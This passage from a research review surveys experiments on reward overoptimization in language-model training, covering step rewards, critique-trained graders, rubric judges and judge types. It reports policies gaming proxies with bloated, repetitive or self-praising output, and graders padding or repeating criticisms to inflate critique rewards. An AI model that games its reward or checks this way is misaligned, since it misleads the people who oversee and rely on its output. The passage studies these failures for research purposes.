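| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

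(The paper gives 49.3 for step rewards on the second model, but the five scores it lists average 48.3.)

Training with step rewards reached about the same peak accuracy as training with the answer check, and needed about 30% as many training steps to match it. However, the step-reward runs later collapsed. Reporting only the best checkpoint hides this collapse, and finding that checkpoint requires the gold reward. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse and gave the highest scores. For the second model, most of the improvement came from one benchmark, AMC23.

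Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, also found that a policy trained on step rewards alone shortened its responses until they were meaningless. Combining step rewards with the answer check raised accuracy on a standard test set from 61.2% to 64.4% for a small model and from 69.8% to 72.0% for a larger one.

The advantage that Lightman and colleagues found for step labels under best-of-n therefore carries over only partly to training. Step labels can speed up learning and add a few points when an answer check keeps the policy solving the problem. When a learned reward is the only signal, they have shown no reliable advantage over outcome labels and may fail sooner. Some of that weakness comes from how the step scores are combined, since taking their minimum instead of their sum delayed the collapse about tenfold with the same labels. These experiments plot rewards against training steps,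 so they can't show which label format withstands more KL divergence.

They also use the final answer as the gold reward, which could hide a benefit of step labels. If a policy stops reaching right answers through bad reasoning, its accuracy on an answer check doesn't improve and may even fall. Detecting the better reasoning would require a gold reward for the steps. Formal verification tools could provide one for some problems, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers have begun using them to train step-level verifiers.

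## Written critiques against bare scores

A written critique can point to a fault, as a step label does, and also explain why the fault matters. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, ran the most direct test found so far of whether that explanation makes a proxy harder to exploit. They trained one proxy on an expert's full written assessments and another on the expert's scores alone. Policies overoptimized against the scores-only proxy much sooner. The experiment tracks proxy and gold reward over training steps instead of KL divergence, so it is not quite a matched sweep.

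### A strong model as the expert

Ye and Benton wanted to train models on tasks with no objective answer while using fewer expert judgments. They used a strong language model as the expert. It wrote a detailed assessment of each output and then gave the output a score from 0 to 100, which was the gold reward. The policy and the proxy started from the same weaker model.

| | Stories | Experiment plans |
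|---|---|---|
| Policy and proxy | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Task | Write a 1,000-word story on a suggested topic | Write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on an AI alignment proposal |
| Training and test prompts | 500 and 150 | About 300 and 60 |
| Gain from training directly on the expert's scores | 39 points | 18 points |

The gold reward is noisier than in most gold-reward experiments. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of four to five points.

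The last row of the table defines the performance gap, which is the difference between the initial policy and a policy trained on the expert's own scores. Direct training took on the order of 100,000 expert-graded samples, far more than human experts could supply. The performance gap recovered is the share of this gain that a cheaper method achieves:

gap recovered = (gold reward after training − initial gold reward) / (gold reward after direct training − initial gold reward)

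In the story task, recovering 8% of the gap means a gain of about 3 points, and recovering 80% means a gain of about 31. The measure is in effect a rescaled peak gold reward, and it doesn't depend on how far the policy moved to reach that peak. 100% isn't a true ceiling, because direct training eventually made the policy's outputs collapse into repetitive patterns, and Ye and Benton chose the cutoff by hand.

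### Full assessments against scores alone

For the main comparison, the expert graded 20,000 of the initial policy's stories. The first proxy learned to reproduce the whole assessment, including the critique, the deliberation about the score and the score. The second used the same amount of data without the critiques and deliberation, and learned to predict the score by regression, with a numerical output instead of a written one. Ye and Benton then trained a policy against each proxy with reinforcement learning and no KL penalty. At intervals, the expert graded new stories from the current policy, and the proxy trained on those too.

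With full assessments, the policy recovered the whole gap, using about a third as many expert samples as direct training. The schedule allowed 800 training steps between updates, with 10,000 new assessments each time. With scores alone, overoptimization began within 200 steps of every update. Each step used 64 stories, so it began after at most 12,800 stories, fewer than the expert had scored for the proxy's initial training.

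Ye and Benton also tracked how well each proxy agreed with the expert as the policy changed. An output's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of other outputs for the same prompt. The advantage correlation is the correlation between the proxy's advantages and the expert's on each prompt, averaged over prompts. If the expert gives four stories 40, 50, 60 and 70 and the proxy gives them 75, 80, 85 and 90, the correlation is 1, even though the proxy's scores are far too high. The measure is suitable for comparing formats because a constant offset or a change of scale doesn't affect it.

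Each update sharply raised the correlation between the scores-only proxy and the expert on the current policy's stories. Within a few hundred steps, that correlation fell steeply, along with the gold reward. The correlation fell much less for the proxy trained on full assessments. Fresh scores were therefore informative about current stories, but the scores-only proxy didn't generalize to the stories the policy wrote next.

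A simple argument connects this correlation to the gold curve. Suppose one training step raises the probability of each output in proportion to its proxy advantage. The change in expected gold reward is then approximately

η × average(proxy advantage × gold reward),

where η is the step size. A positive correlation on each prompt therefore predicts that gold reward will rise. In practice, this kind of estimate mostly predicted gains even while gold reward was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that incoherent or overlong stories can cause a sudden collapse that the approximation misses.

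Correlation measured before training also predicted robustness poorly. The researchers trained new policies from scratch against the assessment-trained proxies from successive rounds. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well near the initial policy, but after several hundred steps, those from later rounds agreed more. The second- and third-round proxies recovered the full gap, but the first-round proxy, which had been trained only on the initial policy's stories, did not.

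With smaller budgets of 9,000 or even 3,000 initial assessments, and half as many at each update, the story policy still recovered about 80% of the gap before training became unstable. In the experiment-plan task, 3,000 initial assessments were enough to recover the whole gap. But Ye and Benton ran each method with just one or two random seeds and tested the scores-only proxy only on stories.

### Putting the same feedback in a prompt

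The expert's text helped much less when Ye and Benton put it in the proxy's prompt. In one method, the expert model read ten graded examples and wrote a rubric for the proxy to follow. In another, they gave the proxy five complete assessments as examples. They also tried writing a separate rubric, or choosing separate examples, for each task.

| Use of the expert's feedback | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, plans | Overoptimization in the story task |
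|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched proxy) | 8% | 39% | Within a few hundred steps |
| One rubric | Up to 35% | About 35% | Little further gain after the first revised rubric |
| One set of examples | Largely ineffective | Largely ineffective | Sooner than with rubrics |
| A rubric for each task | Very little | No improvement | Gold reward barely rose |
| Examples for each task | About 35% | No improvement | Plateau after about two rounds, then a collapse at step 700 |
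| Fine-tuning on full assessments | 80–100% | 100% | Generally stable for 500–800 steps between updates |

The collapse at step 700 happened because the stories grew extremely long and switched languages. Rubrics failed less obviously. After the first rounds, the proxy gave nearly every story close to its maximum score, so its scores no longer separated good stories from bad ones, and rewriting the rubric didn't fix this.

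Haiku 4.5 was already a fairly good judge of experiment plans, and no prompt improved its judgment. These figures also somewhat overstate how well the unmodified proxy performed, because Ye and Benton had the expert check the policy every 50 to 100 steps and kept the checkpoint before gold reward fell. Even this baseline therefore relied on expert samples.

The prompting methods did use fewer of those samples. For stories, rubrics needed about 3,000, which is 50 times fewer than direct training, while the most sample-efficient fine-tuning needed up to 20 times fewer. However, each rubric drew on only ten assessments, and most of the remaining samples were used to choose among candidate rubrics and check for overoptimization. The difference between 35% and 80% therefore reflects both how much text the proxy learned from and whether that text changed its weights.

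### Why the text might help

The result has at least three possible explanations. A written assessment contains more information than a score because it identifies what the expert liked and disliked. Training on assessments also teaches the proxy to reason about a story before scoring it, while the scores-only proxy produces a number immediately. Finally, assessments supply many more training targets, since the proxy learns to predict every word instead of a single number.

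Writing a critique before the score was not enough by itself to close the gap for stories. The untouched proxy also wrote critiques first, because it used the expert's grading prompt, but it recovered only 8% of the gap.

A second control tested whether the proxy needed the expert's scores or exact words. Ye and Benton showed the proxy the expert's assessment and had it write its own. They discarded any that mentioned the expert's, then trained the proxy to write the rest without seeing the expert's assessment. The policy recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as when the proxy learned to copy the expert's text from the same number of samples. The policy did equally well when the proxy saw only the expert's critique, without the score or deliberation. The critique therefore contained all the useful information in the score, and the proxy didn't have to imitate the expert's wording. But the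 proxy still learned to write long assessments, so this control doesn't show whether the gain came from better information, better reasoning or more training targets.

The choice of gold reward may also favor written critiques. The expert wrote a critique and then derived a score from it, and the assessment-trained proxy learned to do the same. A human expert might instead score a story by overall impression and justify the score afterwards, which would make the critique a less reliable guide to the score.

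*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) provides indirect evidence that more training targets alone are not enough. Its reward model writes a critique and marks good and bad phrases in the policy's output, which receive rewards of +1 and −1 respectively. On a summarization task, marking about 30% of the words gave a score of 0.291 for overlap with human summaries, compared with 0.262 for ordinary training on a single reward. Marking about 70% lowered the score to 0.196, because many of the extra labels fell on words with little meaning.

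In the same experiments, removing the written reasoning from the annotations lowered average accuracy on coding problems from 66.1% to 59.2%, below the 62.5% from a single reward. But this doesn't isolate the effect of training on critiques, because the annotating model may also mark phrases less accurately when it doesn't reason first.

### Checking a grader's reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *R-Align*. They trained two graders to write critiques, using the same preference labels for both, but checked only one grader's critiques against reference reasons. The label-only grader received a reward of 1 whenever it chose the right response. The other received 1 only if it also gave the right reasons, as judged by another language model. Both graders reasoned and received one number per judgment, so neither whether they reasoned nor the number of training targets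 can explain a difference between them.

The 8-billion-parameter versions of the two graders were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written justifications, choosing the right response 72.9% and 73.1% of the time. But the label-only grader gave unsound reasons for 44.6% of its correct choices, compared with 34.6% for the grader trained with checked reasons. A policy trained against the label-only grader averaged 57.6 on eight benchmarks, slightly below the 58.1 for a policy trained against the untrained grader. A policy trained against the grader with checked reasons averaged 59.7.

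Lai and colleagues also trained a policy with each of two existing graders whose accuracies on HelpSteer3 were within a point of each other. Both policies' proxy rewards rose steadily, but one policy kept improving on the benchmarks while the other's performance collapsed. The grader that led to the collapse gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other. Across all their graders, accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the policy's final performance, while the share of judgments with both the right choice and sound reasons had a correlation of 0.95. The 0.95 figure comes from only a handful of graders, several of them closely related.

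*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked reasons against human critiques and found a larger benefit in creative writing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *EnGRICH* also trained policies against both kinds of grader.

| Experiment | Measure of the policy | Labels only | Labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
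| Lai and colleagues, 8B grader | Average of eight benchmarks | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B grader | Average of eight benchmarks | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Creative writing score | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | Wins against the other policy | 39.4% | 52.3% |
| *EnGRICH* | Creative writing score | 19.2 | 21.4 |

All five comparisons favor graders trained on reasons, but they measure the policy only at the end of training, so they can't show whether its peak was higher or came later. Some of the added information also came from stronger models. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons for Lai and colleagues, and in *EnGRICH* another strong model turned human critiques into checklists.

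The benefit also depends heavily on the method. In the tests reported in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the paper's grader averaged 63.4% accuracy on seven benchmarks, against 61.6% without the critique reward. (The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, but its listed scores average 63.4%.) *EnGRICH* tested the same method on two other base models, where it scored 66.3% and 67.2%, against 65.9% and 67.4% for label-only training. *EnGRICH*'s own method scored 69.2% and 70.3%. It checks critiques point by point, but it also uses the missing points to help the grader revise failed judgments, so the improvement doesn't come only from rewarding better reasons.

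### Exploiting a critique reward

Rewarding a grader for its critiques creates another proxy, which graders have learned to exploit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes two such cases. At first, the reward was recall, the share of the human critique's points that also appeared in the grader's. The grader learned to write an excessive number of criticisms so that some would match, and its reward rose while its benchmark accuracy fell.

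The researchers switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the grader's own points that match the human's. The grader earned the critique reward if its F1 was above 0.5. After extended training, it began to repeat identical criticisms. A hypothetical human critique with two points shows how both tricks could work, if the comparison counts each repetition as a match:

| Grader's critique | Recall | Precision | F1 |
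|---|---|---|---|
| One matching point and one wrong point | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Both matching points and eight wrong ones | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| One matching point five times and one wrong point | 50% | 83% | 0.63 |

Packing a critique with points achieves perfect recall but a low F1. Repeating points raises F1 above the threshold without adding insight. In the experiment, the critique reward rose while the reward for correct choices fell, which shows overoptimization of the grader. The researchers then told the model that compares critiques to check for repeated points first.

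A learned critique reward also becomes less accurate as the grader changes. Human critiques covered only part of the data, so the researchers trained another model to predict the critique reward for the rest. This model gradually lost accuracy during training when they froze it, but stayed accurate when they kept updating it on the grader's latest critiques.

Rewarding only the critique can disconnect it from the verdict. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a grader trained this way gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. With label-only training, the share of the grader's reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. All four methods in the table of policy results therefore reward a critique only if the verdict is also correct. Judging critiques by their usefulness instead is difficult, since *Critique-RL* (2025) found that rewards based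 on the original and revised answers were not enough to train a satisfactory critic.

### The missing controls

The comparisons with matched labels suggest that information in the critiques accounts for at least part of their benefit. Three more proxies in Ye and Benton's story experiment could show how much:

- A proxy that writes its own assessment but receives a reward only for matching the expert's score. If it withstands optimization as well as the assessment-trained proxy, the benefit comes from reasoning.
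- A proxy trained on the expert's assessments of other stories with the same scores. It would have as many words to learn from, but no information about why a particular story earned its score.
- A proxy that learns from the correct assessments but then predicts the score without writing anything. If it remains robust, the critiques improved its judgment even without reasoning at the time of scoring.

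Each would need the same expert samples and update schedule as the original pair, several random seeds, and a plot of gold reward against KL divergence. The scores-only proxy should also be tested with updates every 100 steps and proportionally fewer samples per update. If this closed most of the gap, bare scores might need more frequent updates but not more expert labels.

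## Rubric checks and stronger judges

Ye and Benton used rubrics only as instructions for a proxy that gave one overall score. Rubrics can also supply the reward directly, with a judge model answering yes or no to each criterion, but policies still learn to exploit that reward. A stronger judge greatly reduces this exploitation if the gold reward is the same rubric applied more carefully, but helps much less if the gold reward is an overall judgment of quality.

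### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the output should do and negative for something it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the judge's answers as follows:

R = ( Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ) / Σ |wₖ|

Here gₖ is 1 if the judge decides that criterion k holds and 0 if not. The first sum covers the positive criteria, the second covers the negative ones, and dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

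Summary B from the pool example said that the council's vote was unanimous, when it was really five to four. A careful judge and a lenient one might score it like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Careful judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the decision to close the pool | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the result of the vote | 3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the repair cost | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Contradicts the article | −2 | Yes | No |
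| **Reward** | | **0.5** | **1.0** |

The lenient judge credits the second criterion because the summary mentions a result, and overlooks the contradiction. No judge can prevent easy criteria from making up for a serious failure. In this example, adding three trivial criteria worth 2 points each would raise the careful judge's reward from 0.5 to 0.69.

### One rubric, two training judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical or science questions, each with its own rubric. One of two judges supplied the proxy reward. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

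The panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) supplied the reference reward, which serves as the gold reward. It graded the same responses with the same rubrics and weights, so any gap between the proxy and reference rewards comes from differences between the judges.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They defined the exploitation rate as

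weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

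Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with the weak judge on the medical questions, showed a similar rise of about 25 points.

The rate describes only the mix of new credits, so part of its rise could come from slowing progress. Once a policy has made most of the real improvements it can, a larger share of its new credits will be criteria that switch between "no" and "yes" by chance. The reference reward gives clearer evidence of overoptimization. In the weak-judge medical run, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450 while the proxy reward kept rising.

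The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The weak-judge policy rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost a quarter of its gain, but the scores they list give about 19%. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level.

The two training judges differed less in their agreement with human experts. The strong judge scored about 80 and the weak one 75 to 76 on macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally. The panel members scored 79 to 81, no better than the strong judge, so some of the exploitation that remained with the strong judge may be panel error. Although the two judges were only four to six points apart on this fixed test, the run trained with the strong judge kept improving, while the run trained with the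 weak one peaked before the halfway point.

### How judges give too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types of failure. The pool summaries can illustrate them:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%).** The criterion asks for the closing date and the repair cost, and the judge accepts the date alone.
- **Treating implied content as stated (35%).** The criterion asks the summary to say that the vote was close, and the judge infers this from a mention of a long debate.
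- **Matching the topic instead of the claim (29%).** The criterion asks for the five-to-four result, and the judge accepts any mention of a vote.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policies seem to have exploited more errors of the same kinds, which a better judge makes less often but still makes.

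These errors mostly go in the same direction. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model both scored 25,600 responses during training. The training method discarded about a quarter of the responses because the two judges disagreed too much, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher score in 99.6% of those cases. One rubric required a clear statement that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden, but GPT-4o-mini gave a high score to a response that argued the opposite. Errors in the same direction do not cancel out over many criteria, so a long rubric offers little protection against them.

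### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect judge can reward a poor answer if the rubric is incomplete. To separate this problem from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the initial policy. The same three panel models judged both policies' answers, once with the rubric and once without it.

They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the initial policy on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. Its overall rating fell by a point, and its responses became nearly three times as long.

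The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. A rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but it can't list every way the answer could be bloated or wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics, so the evidence for this explanation is only correlational.

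The rubric-free verdict is not neutral either, because it depends on the judges' instructions. These required separate ratings of completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and a lower score for a long answer with several errors than for a shorter, accurate one. That is sensible for medical questions, but it penalizes what the rubrics had encouraged. With different instructions, the same models might have given higher scores.

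The choice of gold reward changes the conclusion about the same medical runs:

| Gold reward | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Panel using the training rubrics | Peaked, then slipped | Best near the end of training |
| HealthBench score | Rose by 0.08, then lost 0.02 | Rose by 0.10, then stayed nearly level |
| Overall rating without a rubric, change from the start | −2.26 | −0.95 |

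A strong judge almost prevents overoptimization by either of the first two standards. By the third, it roughly halves the damage, but the policy still ends up worse than it was before training. HealthBench is also less independent than its separate criteria suggest, because 76% of their weight rewards the presence of content, so it can miss some of the same faults.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger loss using a narrower part of HealthBench. Ordinary rubric training reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0 and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 62.5 to 29.5. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers raised the scores to 66.3 and 75.6.

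Developers can look for gaps in a rubric before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write a bad answer that passes every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. Another model confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. Over several rounds, this raised the rubrics' accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 70% to 77% while hardly increasing the number of criteria. Policies trained on the revised rubrics came first on 13 of 15 measures, but without scores during training we can't tell whether their performance also peaked later.

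### Rewards that diverge inside one rubric

A policy can also sacrifice a quality that the rubric includes. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. During training, the total rubric reward kept rising while communication style stagnated and scores on the conciseness criteria fell steadily.

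The total is a weighted average of the dimension scores, so this trade can raise it. Suppose one dimension has 80% of the weight and another has 20%, and both start at 0.5. If the policy raises the first to 0.7 and lets the second fall to 0.2, the total rises to 0.6. The training judge's own scores show the drop in the second dimension, so developers can detect it without a stronger judge, but they cannot use those scores to detect the loss of a quality that the rubric omits.

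Xia and colleagues changed how the dimension scores are combined. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and their method standardizes the scores on each dimension within that group before averaging the dimensions equally. A response must score higher than the others on several dimensions to get a high reward. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, this raised the average score over steps 400 to 600 from 67.4 to 72.5, although the total rubric reward rose at almost the same rate as before. Two policies with the same proxy reward can thus differ noticeably in gold reward. Averaging the dimensions without standardizing them lowered the benchmark score to 64.8, because dimensions with widely spread scores then dominated the average.

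They also trained a policy against a reward model that had learned from preference comparisons. This comes unusually close to a direct test of two feedback formats, since the policy and benchmark stayed the same:

| Proxy reward | Peak score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics | 70.8 | 67.4 |
| Preference reward model | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Both, with their overlap removed | 81.2 | 79.6 |

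The initial policy scored 61.8. The rubric run peaked lower and lost more afterwards, the opposite of what we would expect if more detailed feedback were harder to exploit. But the two proxies came from different judges and data, and Arena-Hard's pairwise judging may favor a proxy trained on comparisons. Combining the formats gave the best result, which suggests that the preference model captured qualities missing from the rubrics.

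### Whether a fixed bias can separate the curves

In all these experiments the gold reward comes from another fallible judge, so that judge's bias could explain why the gold and proxy curves diverge. *Rubric Dropout*, whose medical run peaked near step 240, argues that a fixed bias would only shift a curve up or down and could not make gold reward fall while proxy reward rises.

Whether this is right depends on what stays fixed. Suppose that an answer's true quality falls from 0.5 to 0.4 during training.

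| Bias in the proxy judge | Proxy reward at the start | Proxy reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.2 to every answer | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Credits 40% of the criteria that an answer fails | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Adds 0.5 to answers that praise themselves, whose share rises from 0% to 80% | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The argument holds for the first two biases, since proxy reward falls along with quality. It fails for the third because the policy changes how often the judge's rule applies, even though the rule itself stays the same.

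Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built this third case on purpose. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the reward

biased score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the clean score came from an ordinary rubric judge. The bonus was 1 if a second judge detected a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a rigid format, and each run used one of them. The clean score serves as the gold reward, and the experimenters know exactly what separates it from the proxy.

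In six of eight settings, the biased score kept rising while the clean score fell or leveled off. In the other two, the policy never found the bias during training, probably because the feature was rare in those tasks. The rule stayed constant in every run, so a fixed bias can make the two scores diverge.

Policies discovered the biases at times ranging from step 68, for a warm tone in medical answers, to step 478, for self-praise in an instruction-following task. Wang and colleagues found that policies discovered a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers early in training. Ordinary learning would then spread the feature before the bonus had much effect. Such a bias would be hard to notice in a static test because the feature would look like a sign of quality.

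A divergence caused by a bias in the proxy judge is still overoptimization, so the third case supports the conclusion of *Rubric Dropout* even though the paper's argument fails there. But a bias in the gold judge can cause a divergence without any overoptimization. Suppose the gold judge subtracts 0.3 from any answer made of headed lists, and the share of such answers rises from 10% to 90%. The average gold reward then falls by 0.24 with no change in quality. Diverging curves therefore show that the two judges score the policy's learned behavior differently, but they don't show which judge is right.

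*Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that its test can't rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy, but it offers other evidence that the policy's answers got worse. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit. These are faults by almost any standard. Gold scores in science also fell 22 points from their peak, and the judge's bias would have to be very large to produce a drop of that size.

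### Changing the criteria during training

*Rubric Dropout* ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns a reward every time. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable.

Dropping about half the criteria hardly changed the peak gold score of the 8-billion-parameter model, which rose from 31.2 to 31.5 in medicine and from 67.5 to 69.8 in science. It mainly slowed the decline after the peak. The average gold score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1 instead of 28.2 in medicine and 57.4 instead of 50.4 in science. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave worse results than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task.

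The medical gain from dropout is uncertain. For a 4-billion-parameter model, two runs with dropout and identical settings averaged 26.2 and 23.1, while the run without dropout averaged 23.2. The science gain is larger, and Xia and colleagues also found that dropout improved Arena-Hard scores by about two points.

### No KL axis

The four main studies of rubric overoptimization (Mahmoud et al., Wang et al., Xia et al. and *Rubric Dropout*) all plot reward against training steps rather than KL divergence from the initial policy, which may distort the comparison between judges. In medicine, responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one. A response's KL divergence is summed over its tokens, so the weak-judge policy had probably moved further from the initial policy by the same step. Some of its decline could be due to that extra distance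 instead of a less robust reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues estimate the per-token KL divergence between the same checkpoint's output distributions with and without the rubric in its prompt. The two distributions move closer together as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. This measure tracked the reference reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak. It could help developers decide when to stop training, but it doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

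*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* varied the strength of a KL penalty. With the strongest penalty reported, 0.04, training a policy with the paper's revised rubrics lowered its appropriateness score only from 54.1 to 53.6 and raised its coverage of the relevant content only from 26.6 to 28.4. The penalty prevented most of the harm and most of the benefit, as we would expect if the policy had barely changed during training.

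As in OpenAI's analysis of Goodhart's law, keeping only the initial policy's responses that satisfy a rubric gives a KL divergence of −log p from that policy, where p is the share of its responses that satisfy the rubric. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) proves that this is the smallest divergence possible for a policy that always satisfies the rubric. The same minimum applies to any score threshold, with p as the share of responses that meet it, so it offers a way to relate rubric scores to KL divergence.

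This gives only a minimum for how far a trained policy has moved, and it is hard to estimate for long rubrics. The medical rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* average about 30 criteria. If the initial policy met each one independently 60% of the time, it would meet all of them about twice in ten million attempts, which gives a minimum of 15 nats. Researchers who have saved their checkpoints could more easily estimate the actual divergence by sampling, without calling a judge again.

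## The same labels through two kinds of judge

Experiments that compare feedback formats change the labels, and often also the kind of model that learns from them, as in Ye and Benton's story experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) kept the labels the same and changed the proxy. Some proxies gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned first. The type of proxy made a large difference to the trained policies, so a similar difference between two feedback formats might come entirely from the type of model rather than the labels.

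### One gold judge and sixteen runs

The task was writing short stories. Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the gold judge, using 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit. Both stories in a pair answered the same prompt, and the one with more votes counted as better. The judge reads both stories and outputs A or B without reasoning. It picked the story with more votes in 79% of held-out pairs.

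The gold judge then labeled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and smaller Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from these binary labels. Supervised fine-tuning trained the answer-only judges to output the gold verdict. Reinforcement learning rewarded the reasoning judges for reaching the gold verdict after writing out their reasoning.

Raychev and colleagues used each proxy to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO. At every step, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the proxy picked a winner, and the update made the winner more probable relative to the loser. They had the proxy judge each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the verdicts conflicted. They tried eight combinations of policy size and judge size with each kind of judge, for about 460 steps per run.

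A judge that only compares stories gives them no scores, so the experiment measures gold reward with Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry rewards on another scale. The policy wrote new stories every ten steps, and the gold judge compared stories from different snapshots. If two snapshots have ratings R₁ and R₂, then

P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. All sixteen runs share one gold scale, but each proxy's ratings form a separate scale, so the difference between a run's proxy Elo and gold Elo isn't meaningful.

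### The more accurate judges trained worse policies

The reasoning judges predicted the gold verdicts on human-written stories more accurately than the answer-only judges at every size. But the answer-only judges produced the higher peak gold Elo in seven of the eight matched settings:

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in peak gold Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
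| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The mean lead is 126 points, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. It falls only to 107 when each run's five best snapshots are used instead of its single best one. However, the intervals come from resampling the gold judge's comparisons, and each setting had one training run per kind of judge, so the intervals don't measure how much the results would change with another random seed.

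Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained by answer-only judges. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, gold Elo fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while the rating from the policy's own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. An off-the-shelf reasoning judge, not trained on the gold labels, produced a policy rated 542 at step 460.

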